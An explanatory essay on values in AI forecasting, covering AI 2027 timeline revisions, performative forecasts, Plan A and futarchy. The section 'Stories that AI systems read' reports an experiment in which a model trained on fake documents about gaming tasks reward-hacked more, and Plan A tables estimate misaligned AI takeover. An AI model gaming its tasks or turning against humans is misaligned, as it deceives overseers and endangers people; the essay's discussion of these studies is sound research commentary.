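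The team did state its uncertainty, but the title reached more people than the explanation. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode, 2027, with its new medians. Comparing 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median, the end of 2030, suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. The group accepted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

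| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates follow from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier. The group based the change on evidence. New models had continued METR's fast trend, for example, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of how long a task AI would need to handle before it could automate coding. Nothing suggests that he had changed his mind about how bad late warnings are compared with early ones.

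In the mid-2026 update, the medians moved slightly earlier again, but the AI Futures Project also clarified what it was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, governments slowing it down. Previously, some of its forecasters had made that assumption while its published material implied the opposite. The group thinks the new forecasts are more informative. They probably are for a government deciding whether to slow AI down, which needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. But the medical school needs a date that allows for the chance that the government will act.

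## The view that a published forecast is an act, not only a description

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it describes. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but companies, investors and governments can read AI forecasts and change their plans. For example, a government may decide to slow AI down partly because officials have read a forecast. Some critics conclude that people who publish such forecasts help decide what happens, and can't claim only to describe it.

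### Saffron Huang's objection

Soon after AI 2027 came out, Saffron Huang, a researcher on the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, called the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", in a post quoted in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She thought that AI 2027's emphasis on its authors' research and forecasting record would make most readers see the story as basically inevitable. People who think a disaster is inevitable have little reason to look for ways to prevent it. She asked why AI 2027 used a footnote to express its authors' hope that it wouldn't happen, instead of drawing attention to "points of leverage for human agency".

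In the conversation that followed, Huang complained that the story leaves readers few decisions to make. AI spreads through the economy as if nobody chose to buy it. The main turning point is a committee vote of 6–4 or 4–6, so two people determine whether humanity dies out or settles the solar system. She would have preferred an explanation of what drives AI progress and how people could change its direction. She did not think stating wide margins of error solved the problem, because readers have already fixed on the one path they were shown.

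Any readers who thought the story was inevitable were more certain than its authors, whose median dates for AGI were later than 2027. But Huang offers little evidence of how readers reacted beyond her own impression and the reaction of a friend in AI safety, who found the scenario depressing. At least one other reader saw it as a way to get politicians to act. A frightening forecast can discourage some people and spur others to act, and nobody can tell from the text alone which effect is larger.

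### The authors' replies

Kokotajlo answered Huang online, and she summarised his replies for Reboot. He repeated that the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy, and added that they didn't expect to influence events much. The team planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who had seen where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to "trying to get a handful of powerful people to pull strings".

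The team's hopes don't answer the objection, because a forecast can encourage a race even if its authors fear one. Whether the team has much influence is a factual question, and Huang thought Kokotajlo underestimated his own. Within weeks of publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that 166,000 people had watched one of their interviews and that team members had given talks at Harvard and at OpenAI, one of the companies whose behaviour they were forecasting. This is evidence that people were paying attention, but it doesn't show that anyone acted differently as a result.

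Kokotajlo's point about planning is stronger. A minister who expects AI to improve slowly has no reason to spend money or political capital preparing for anything faster. Huang accepted this but asked why the team hadn't waited and published the recommendations with the scenario. The AI Futures Project published posts called "What you can do about AI 2027" and "Early US policy priorities for AGI" later in 2025, but its full plan, AI 2040, came 15 months after the scenario.

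Kokotajlo and Huang both want to avoid the race ending, and they disagree mostly about how readers respond to it. Their dispute fits Friedman's view that people with the same goals often disagree because they predict different consequences. Huang mainly asked for more explanation of causes, which forecasters can provide by adding conditional forecasts without changing any probabilities. The dispute would become one about values if she wanted forecasters to soften an accurate forecast because it might discourage people.

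### Stories that AI systems read

Forecasts also reach AI systems, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of internet text. Some critics told the team that stories about AI systems turning against humans could teach future systems to do the same. A model that has learned to continue text in typical ways might treat killing everyone as the typical behaviour of a superintelligence.

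The AI Futures Project's response, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that a model's values depend much less on the text it first learns to predict than on later training, when developers reward some kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's Claude, for example, mostly acts like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the robots of science fiction.

They also discuss an Anthropic experiment that seems to count against their view. Researchers trained one version of Claude on fake documents saying Claude often games its tasks to get a high score, and another on fake documents saying it never does. The first version gamed a difficult task more often. This tendency fell steeply after any further training that addressed the model's behaviour, though a slight increase remained in one condition.

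The team concludes that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that any harm is much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about the future of AI. Weighing the two requires a value judgment about whether to publish, but that judgment gives the team no reason to change its estimate of the probability that AI systems will turn against humans.

According to a footnote, though, this may understate their influence, since an AI system might recognise itself in the story if the scenario proves "eerily accurate". The argument also doesn't apply to human readers, because a scenario that makes up a tiny fraction of a language model's training data may be the only detailed forecast of AI that a busy official reads all year.

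### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast self-fulfilling if it makes itself correct and self-defeating if it makes itself incorrect. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases is self-defeating if it leads a government to impose social distancing that keeps cases low.

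A forecast's effect depends on how people respond to each other. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Savers in a bank run are trackers, because they withdraw money when they expect others to. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits. If everyone believes a forecast, trackers tend to make it true and hermits to make it false.

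A believable forecast of a race between AI companies could help to start one, because a company that would prefer to move carefully may still race if it expects its rivals to. Governments that believe the forecast might instead step in to try to prevent the race.

A self-defeating warning is hard to score. If AI 2027 frightened governments into preventing a race, its race ending would not happen, and people checking the scenario would count this as a mistake. They couldn't tell from the track record alone whether the warning had worked or the forecast had been wrong from the start.

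Moore's law is a forecast that helped to make itself true. It began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a computer chip was growing. As Sarma and colleagues describe, the Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments to coordinate their long-term plans. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't match the predicted pace.

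Firms could coordinate on Moore's law only because physics allowed them to keep shrinking components. A forecast that chips would become a thousand times faster every year would not have come true, however many people believed it. But within the range of what was possible, a shared expectation probably affected how much firms invested and when. Sarma and colleagues think shared AGI timelines could likewise help people coordinate safety research and regulation, but such timelines could equally lead companies to race each other.

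### When an accurate public forecast exists

If people react to forecasts, it may seem that no public forecast can be accurate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) describes the problem as an infinite regress. If forecasters adjust a forecast to allow for people's reactions, people react to the adjusted forecast too, so the forecasters must adjust it again, and so on.

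Suppose that the more likely a disaster seems, the more people do to prevent it, so that publishing a probability *P* makes the true probability 1 − *P*. Publishing 30% makes the true probability 70%, and correcting the forecast to 70% makes it 30%. The forecaster could keep switching between the two indefinitely, but a forecast of 50% would be accurate, because publishing it makes the true probability 50%.

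The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that under fairly general conditions a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. In Palacio-Vera's notation, *P* is the public forecast and *p* = *R*(*P*) is the outcome, where *R* describes how people react. A forecast *P\** is accurate if *R*(*P\**) = *P\**, and such a value is called a fixed point. At least one exists if *R* is bounded and continuous, which means that the outcome stays within fixed limits and that a small change in the forecast never makes it jump.

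For probabilities, we can see why by drawing a graph of the true probability against the published one, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because the true probability can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the true probability can't be above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

The theorem doesn't give forecasters a way to find this point. To find it, they would have to know *R*, which includes how far people will believe them, and AI forecasters know little about this. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

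Continuity can fail too. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, a government imposes social distancing only if the published chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Any forecast of 50% or less therefore leads to an outbreak, and any higher forecast prevents one, so no published probability is accurate.

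*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can still be calibrated, meaning their probabilities match how often events happen, if they sometimes choose between forecasts at random. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could toss a coin each time and publish either 50% or 51%. Outbreaks would follow about half of these forecasts, so the record would look excellent to anyone who grouped the two figures together. But the forecasts would be almost useless as warnings, because they would barely differ whether or not an outbreak followed. Perdomo concludes that accurate forecasts of this kind are always achievable but often undesirable.

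### Three accurate forecasts of one race

There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes a probability *p* that two AI companies will race, and that both companies are trackers. If *p* is at most 0.3, the companies mostly hold back, and the true probability is 0.1. If *p* is at least 0.7, each expects the other to race, and the true probability is 0.9. Between these values of *p*, the true probability is 2*p* − 0.5.

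| Published probability | True probability after publication | Accurate? | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | No | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | No | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | No | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.09 |

Each of the forecasts 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would match the true probability once published. The Brier penalty rules out 0.5, because an event with a 50% chance is hard to predict. But it doesn't distinguish 0.1 from 0.9, which both have an expected penalty of 0.09.

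The forecaster can therefore be equally honest, accurate and well scored whether they publish 0.1, which makes a race unlikely, or 0.9, which makes one very likely. Someone who thinks a race would be terrible has a good reason to publish 0.1, while someone who thinks it would bring cures for diseases sooner, and that this matters more, has a reason to publish 0.9.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a newspaper's AI system predicts whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The paper also shows that when forecasts affect events, the usual scoring rules can reward an inaccurate forecast more than an accurate one.

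Scores can also favour a bad outcome because it is easier to predict. If publishing a 0.95 probability of a race would make the true probability 0.95, and publishing 0.1 would make it 0.1, the expected Brier penalty would be about 0.05 for the high forecast and 0.09 for the low one. A forecaster who cared only about the score would then publish 0.95 and help to cause the race.

### The forecast's content and the decision to publish

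Defenders of value-free forecasting could say that the value judgment here concerns only publication, and that choosing between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 is like choosing a topic.

The two choices are different, though. A forecaster who gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by 2028 can normally settle on that number before deciding whether to publish it. In the race example, no number is accurate until the forecaster publishes it. Someone who picks 0.1 because a race would be terrible has let a value judgment determine the forecast's content. The forecast will still be accurate and readers can rely on it, so this isn't wishful thinking.

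The forecaster could avoid the judgment by following a rule, such as starting with the probability they would expect if they published nothing and adjusting it for people's reactions until it stops changing. A forecaster who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.3 and then to 0.1, while one who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.7 and then to 0.9. Neither has to ask whether a race would be bad, so the example doesn't prove that values must enter the forecast. Betz similarly pointed out that a scientist could choose a method by rolling a die.

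Douglas's reply to that kind of argument seems stronger here than in the cases she discussed. The forecaster who reaches 0.9 knows that publishing it will probably cause a race, and that publishing 0.1 would be just as accurate and would probably prevent one. It would be hard to excuse publishing 0.9 by saying that a rule produced it.

Conditional forecasts are a better solution. The forecaster could write, "If each company expects the other to race, the chance of a race is 90%, and if each expects the other to hold back, it is 10%." Both parts are true whatever the companies believe. Similarly, the Covid-19 forecaster can say that an outbreak will happen without social distancing and won't happen with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general if the conditions cover every way the forecast affects the event. A forecast conditional only on government policy, for example, would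 still be performative if it also led investors to spend more on AI.

Conditional forecasts have two drawbacks. People can check a forecast only if its condition is met, so mistakes in the others may never be found. Readers also can't learn from them whether there will be a race, because that depends on what the companies expect.

The problem of several accurate forecasts also arises only if people react strongly. There can be more than one accurate forecast only if, somewhere along the scale, raising the published probability *p* by one percentage point raises the true probability by at least one point. In the race example, the true probability rises by two points in the middle of the scale. If the true probability were instead 0.3 + 0.2*p*, the only accurate forecast would be 0.375. Publishing it might still make a race slightly more likely, which is a reason to think carefully before publishing,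 but the forecaster would not have to choose between accurate numbers. Whether values have to enter the content of AI forecasts in this way therefore depends partly on how much influence the forecasts have.

### Evidence that forecasts move investment and policy

Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts of AGI drive funding, attract talent and signal that regulation is urgent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. These effects are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them. Moore's law is its best evidence that forecasts can influence an industry. But chip makers built Moore's law into shared plans for decades, and no single forecast of AGI has been used that way.

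Funding for safety research offers some indirect evidence that forecasts influence what people do. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that predictions of superintelligence affect how people allocate money. It cites OpenAI's grants for research on the safety of superhuman AI, Open Philanthropy's $336 million for alignment research, and the UK's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists support. These funders take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, perhaps because of forecasts, but they may also have drawn their own conclusions from watching AI systems improve. If the research succeeds, forecasts of an AI catastrophe will be less likely to come true, which is the opposite of what Huang feared.

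There is also little evidence of how AI 2027 affected policy. Vice President Vance had read it when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. One reader took this as proof that the scenario had failed and had mostly taught officials to fear China. Another thought it remarkable that a vice president was willing to consider a pause at all. Both could be wrong about the scenario's effect, because American officials had worried about competition with China for years before it came out.

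To measure the effect, researchers could show AI 2027 to some officials and investors, chosen at random, and compare their later views with those of a group who hadn't read it. They could also test Huang's proposal by giving a third group a version that points out where people could change course. They would learn more about what people believe than about what governments and companies do, because a single decision by a president or chief executive can matter more than the average reader's reaction.

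## The view that values should be declared rather than removed

Several writers defend some version of the idea that forecasters who can't remove every value judgment from their work might still make those judgments visible. They accept that values affect which questions experts ask, and often more than that, but they want readers to be able to tell which conclusions depend on which values.

### Myrdal's value premises

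The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal thought values guide social scientists from the moment they choose their questions, their concepts and the facts they collect. He distrusted technical words such as "equilibrium" and "adjustment" because they sound neutral but suggest things are as they should be. Myrdal went further than Weber and asked researchers to state their main value premises at the start, then show how their practical conclusions follow from them.

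Gunnar Myrdal declared his values in *An American Dilemma* (1944), his study of how the United States treated its Black citizens. His premise was the "American Creed", a belief in liberty, equality and fair opportunity that he thought most Americans shared. This let him call segregation a problem by the country's own standards, and a reader who rejected the Creed could see where to disagree. Myrdal thought a researcher's premise had to be feasible and held by real groups of people.

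Kokotajlo has come close to declaring his values. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he ranked the five dangers of superintelligence that most concern his group. From least to most worrying, they are misuse by terrorists and criminals, the loss of jobs, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI. However, the ranking combines how bad each danger is with how likely it is, which a statement of values should keep separate. Kokotajlo may rank world war below concentration of power because he thinks it less bad or because he thinks it less likely, and only the first is a value judgment.

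Readers may also not know how to use a statement of premises. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who learns that he fears losing control of AI still can't tell whether that fear affected the number, or in which direction.

### Schurz's conditional recommendations

In *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposes stating the values in the conclusion, so that each recommendation has the form "if you value X, then Y is the better course". He agrees with Weber that science can't establish fundamental values. But it can establish what people need to do to get what they want, and an expert can tell them this without wanting the same thing.

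In the simplest case, A can't happen without B, so anyone who values A overall has to accept B. In Schurz's notation, □(A → B) implies OA → OB, where □ means "necessarily" and O means "it is valuable that". Suppose no agreement to slow AI down can last unless each country inspects the other's data centres. Then if a lasting agreement is valuable, so are inspections. Even a forecaster who opposes any slowdown could say this without breaking Hume's Law, because the reader supplies the value judgment.

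The inference works only if B is necessary for A or is the best way to achieve it. Schurz points out that breaking through a wall would let fresh air into a room, but opening a window is better. Most policies have alternatives, and which is best depends on how people weigh the side effects. Schurz therefore includes this weighing in the "if" clause as well. When large groups weigh the side effects differently, he wants experts to work out the best policy for each group and present the results as options.

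He compares two statements that Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, made during the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 it called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view", without weighing the costs against the benefits. In November 2021 it offered two options: a strict lockdown for everyone, or restrictions only on unvaccinated people. The academy favoured the first, but anyone who preferred the second could disagree with it without rejecting the science.

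Conditional recommendations can also make probabilities easier to use. If there is a 5% chance of a serious earthquake, a seismologist can advise people to leave home if they think being caught in it would be more than 20 times as bad as evacuating. A mother with young children and a farmer with livestock might then make different choices. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report the 5% and leave the rest to others, whereas Schurz wants them to explain what the number means for people with different priorities.

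Schurz also thinks that conditional recommendations protect trust. He cites research by Elliott and colleagues, which found that experts who disclose their values gain or lose trust depending on whether the public shares those values. An expert who says "if you value X" has not disclosed a preference, so the public has less to object to. But this works only if readers believe that the expert took equal care over each option, and an academy known to favour one option might not convince them.

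### Elliott's case for managing values

Elliott doubts that experts can hand over every decision that involves values. For example, climate modellers may have to sacrifice some accuracy about global temperatures to predict local rainfall as well as possible. Which matters more depends on what people need the model for. Researchers make many choices like this in a single project, and they can't stop to ask the public about each one.

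Schurz would reply that values have no further role once the question is precise. If the question is how much rain will fall in Kenya, the best model is the one that predicts Kenyan rain most accurately, whatever people's reasons for asking. This is a good answer for a forecaster with one question, but it is less convincing for one who uses the same model to predict when AI will automate coding, how far wages will fall and when China will catch up, because changes that improve one answer may make another worse.

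Elliott would rather work on managing values responsibly than keep debating whether to exclude them. In his book *A Tapestry of Values* (2017), he suggested three conditions for this: scientists should be open about how values influence their work, those values should represent society's main ethical and social priorities, and other researchers and the people affected should have a chance to challenge them.

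Schurz objects that people who let values into science will find it hard to keep the bad ones out. Many studies funded by drug companies are biased in favour of the companies' products, and critics blame commercial values. But if values are unavoidable, the critics need to explain why commercial values are worse than their own. Schurz thinks insisting on democratic values would not help, because voters are deeply divided and a change of government might mean rewriting the textbooks.

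Elliott's partial answer is that scientists who put something else ahead of accuracy have a duty to make that abundantly clear, because people who rely on them usually expect accuracy to come first. An AI company that wants light regulation couldn't satisfy this duty by mentioning that preference in an appendix and then choosing whichever model makes AI look safest. Elliott and Schurz would both reject the resulting forecast, so they disagree less in practice than their theories suggest.

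### A map with several routes

In "Cartography of Pathways" (2015), the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch compared climate assessors to mapmakers. They want assessors to set out several policy paths, each with its goal, means, side effects and underlying value assumptions, and let governments choose among them.

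The IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions shows how this can help. In its models, phasing out nuclear power typically raised the total cost of meeting a strict climate target by about 7%, while limiting bioenergy raised it by about 64%. People who dislike nuclear power, or who worry that energy crops will take land from food crops, can see how much their preference would add to the cost.

Schurz takes people's goals as given, but Edenhofer and Kowarsch expect goals to change. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people revise their goals when they learn what the means involve. A government might set a strict temperature target, discover that it requires enormous plantations, and relax the target. Assessors would then have to draw new paths, so the work goes back and forth between experts and governments.

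### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project put its prediction in *AI 2027* and its recommendation in a separate document, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the plan, as Hamamoto (2026) summarises it in *What Is AI 2040?*, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training while they install monitoring devices.

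From 2030 the countries in the deal follow four principles. They slow AI progress whenever safety requires it, make almost all AI research public, let companies in many countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. To keep it reversible, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapsed. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, the countries stop making it more capable and work on alignment, which means giving AI the goals people intend it to have. In 2040 humans begin to hand over control, and a careful move to superintelligence follows.

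The plan relies on forecasts throughout. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that it avoids a 50-year delay to superintelligence because international deals break down. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group also expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the project needed only three years, a slowdown this long could allow whoever cheated to win.

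Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would lean towards stopping frontier AI development altogether if he became convinced that such deals could stay stable for decades. He would want something faster if he thought a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese Communist Party not to take over the world. His values could be the same in either case as they are now, so this recommendation depends heavily on his forecasts.

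Plan A also comes with something like Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map. The group describes other plans that the United States could follow, and Lifland made a table estimating how each would turn out if the government attempted it from early 2029. According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the others in the table.

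| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a "great future" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 6 | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects | 2 to 3 | 50% | 25% |
| C+: regulate AI at home | 1.5 | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 1 | 25% | 10% |

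The last column contains a value judgment, because someone has to decide which futures are great. If all great futures avoid a misaligned takeover, Lifland's estimates imply a 30% chance that Plan A leads to a future that avoids takeover but isn't great. Readers might be quite happy with some of those futures. The comparison also leaves out Plan S, which would halt frontier AI indefinitely, so people who favour a halt can't see how it compares with the other plans.

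Readers can still turn the table into one of Schurz's conditional recommendations, which anyone can check, whichever group they belong to. If a great future is worth 100 points, any other future is worth nothing, and each year of delay in the second column subtracts *c* points, then Plan A scores 42 − 6*c* and regulating AI at home scores 25 − 1.5*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 3.8. So if a year's delay is less bad for you than losing 3.8% of the value of a great future, you should prefer Plan A to the others in the table. If it is somewhat worse than that, perhaps because you are ill and hoping for a cure, you should prefer domestic regulation.

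### Whether the labels hold

Plan A is broadly a recommendation, but it also contains predictions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat the main proposals as recommendations and everything else as a prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. A supplement explains which is which. He admitted that the group could have been clearer and that there were too many grey areas to list.

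The "citizen's dividend", which supports people after AI has taken their jobs, is one grey area between prediction and recommendation. In the version Hamamoto read, each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people in other countries receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000, so the ratio grows from about 38 to about 111. Kokotajlo recommends the dividend and some foreign aid, but he predicts the gap without recommending it, and he would like the payments to be equal in the long run. Readers who skip the explanation might reasonably think that the group approves of the gap.

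Forecasts of what is politically possible also affect recommendations. Kokotajlo said the group looked for the best proposals among those it could imagine governments adopting. One critic, whom the group paid to find faults in its drafts, complained that this makes it hard to know what the group wants. It might consider a handover to AI in 2040 ideal, or it might prefer a much slower one but think that unrealistic. The critic also worried that the group could make slower paths seem less realistic by leaving them out, which would make Plan A partly performative.

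The date in the title is even harder to classify, because on Alexander's account it is partly a storytelling device, neither a forecast nor a recommendation. Alexander, who stresses that he speaks only for himself, writes that superintelligence follows soon after the handover in 2040 "just for narrative flow". He thinks that if AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them until 2100.

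The estimated chance that governments will adopt Plan A is also a forecast, and it is low. 80,000 Hours reports the authors' estimate as 5% to 20%, while Hamamoto reports it as 3% to 15%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his own estimate. A low chance matters to someone deciding whether to campaign for the plan or for something more modest, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad.

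Publishing two documents is still useful because someone who dislikes Plan A can reject it and keep using AI 2027, or use the estimate of how many chips inspectors would miss. A single document would have given critics of the policy more reason to suspect the forecasts.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In "Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?" (2013), Hanson proposes building the separation into government. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would forecast which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law if the markets clearly estimated that it would raise welfare. Hanson calls this system "futarchy".

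Suppose someone proposes a six-month pause in frontier AI development:

1. In one market, people trade an asset that will pay $1 for each point of national welfare, measured some years later. If the government doesn't pause, the organisers cancel all trades and return the money.
2. A second market trades the same asset, but the organisers cancel those trades if the government does pause.
3. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the pause becomes law.
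4. When the time comes, officials measure welfare and pay whoever holds the asset.

Traders make money by being right, so someone who hates the official measure has the same reason to forecast it accurately as someone who loves it. Values enter through the measure. Suppose traders expect a pause to produce scores of 60 for income and 70 for safety, compared with 70 and 50 without one. If the legislature gives income and safety equal weight, the prices are $65 with a pause and $60 without, so the pause becomes law. If income counts for 80%, the same forecasts produce prices of $62 and $66, and the proposal fails.

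Before the first bet, people have to agree on a formula for welfare, which is itself hard to design, and a rule for how much later years count. They also have to decide who measures the result, who may propose policies, and how large a price difference is "clear". Lobbyists who now try to influence laws would have good reason to try to influence these choices instead.

Futarchy also fixes the ends before anyone knows what must be given up to achieve them, which is what Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted to avoid. Legislators can amend the formula after seeing which policies it favours. But if they do this often, they will in effect be choosing the policies themselves.

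The forecasts can mislead as well. Suppose a pause would always raise welfare, from 30 to 40 if there are alarming signs about AI and from 75 to 80 if there aren't. If traders expect the government to pause only when it sees alarming signs, the price will be $40 with a pause and $75 without, so the pause will appear to lower welfare sharply. The problem shrinks if traders already know everything the government will know when it decides. Otherwise, the organisers could decide a small share of proposals by lottery and pay out only on those.

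Extinction is harder to deal with, because nobody can collect a bet afterwards. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without a pause and 2% with one, and that if people survive, welfare is 80 without a pause and 75 with one. If extinction counts as zero, expected welfare is 72 without a pause and 73.5 with one. But traders who ignore outcomes in which they can't spend their winnings will set prices of $80 and $75, and the pause will be rejected. People could bet on warning signs instead, but they would first have to agree on which signs matter.

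### Hidden values and unread disclosures

Declaring values works only if forecasters know what their values are. People easily overlook assumptions that everyone around them shares. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A praised its detail but thought its political assumptions were unstated. To this commenter, Plan A seemed to assume that by 2028 politicians would see AI as inseparable from competition with China, as the AI safety community does. That assumption is factual, but forecasters can overlook their values in the same way.

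Forecasters don't have to find every hidden value themselves, though. The AI Futures Project paid an outsider to criticise its drafts, then asked for a post setting out the remaining criticisms to accompany the launch. Critics can also test a forecast without knowing anyone's motives. If they change a disputed number and the recommendation stays the same, it doesn't matter much whether fear or hope influenced the original number.

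Long disclosures may also go unread. Plan A is 90 pages, with more than a dozen supplements. Kokotajlo complained that people, many of whom hadn't read it, accused the group of wanting to concentrate power in a global regulator, when the plan proposes that each country regulate its own companies.

Specialists can read such documents on other people's behalf, but they also make mistakes. Hamamoto, who writes for business executives, admits that the first version of his article failed to distinguish Alexander's figure for traceable chips from the scenario's. Putting each label next to the claim it applies to would help more. The authors could state the gap in the dividend and add, in the same sentence, that they would prefer a smaller gap.

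Another objection is that no single document can serve readers with every set of values. If readers disagree about four questions and each question has three possible answers, there are 81 combinations, and nobody will write a report for each. But forecasters need to distinguish between readers' values only where the difference would change what those readers should do. In the example based on Lifland's table, readers could give *c* any value, but most of them need only compare it with a single threshold to know whether to prefer Plan A or domestic regulation.

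Kokotajlo estimates that even Plan A carries about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, though he thinks every alternative is worse. People who believe that nobody may impose such a risk without consent will reject the scale itself, because no value of *c* expresses their view. They need to know which plans would let the public refuse the risk, and what would probably happen if it did. Forecasters could try to answer both questions if someone thought to ask them.

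## Do question wording and outcome thresholds carry values?

Organisers of surveys and forecasting tournaments often replace a vague or loaded term with an operational definition, a measurable threshold that lets people score the answers later. Defenders of value-free forecasting think organisers can do this for any loaded term. Critics reply that the threshold still carries the term's value judgment, because people choose it by asking what matters.

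Papers on how to define machine intelligence disagree about whether such definitions carry values. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) sets out five conditions that an AI system's design should meet. It grants that the name "True Intelligence" is a term of praise, but claims that the conditions are not evaluative. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI always depend on assumptions about what some group values or which goals are worthwhile.

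Both could be right if values affect the choice of threshold but not the answer. We can test this by changing the wording. If two wordings describe the same event but people answer them differently, the wording has caused a bias. If they describe different events, both answers may be correct. Values are involved if people who agree about every event would still answer differently because they care about different things, or if organisers can defend a threshold only by saying what matters.

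### Every task and every job

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in 2025, reports a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at six leading AI venues.

The survey had two questions about when AI would outperform people at everything. In one, 1,714 researchers predicted when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. In the other, 774 researchers predicted when what the survey called full automation of labour would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

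Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore be possible by 2047 at the latest, not 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 editions of the survey also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

Both versions told researchers to "think feasibility, not adoption", so neither was about deployment, though some researchers may have ignored the instruction. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make it a different question.

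Other differences between the questions may have contributed to the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain much of the gap only if they thought disruption very likely. Before the question about full automation, researchers had predicted when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case probably makes people give later dates. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

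Most of the gap between the two dates looks like a bias, because no moral or political view could justify expecting machines to master all jobs decades after all tasks. Values are more likely to affect which date people quote. Both dates are accurate reports of the survey, but someone who wants urgent regulation has a reason to quote 2047 (all tasks), and someone who opposes it has a reason to quote 2116 (all jobs).

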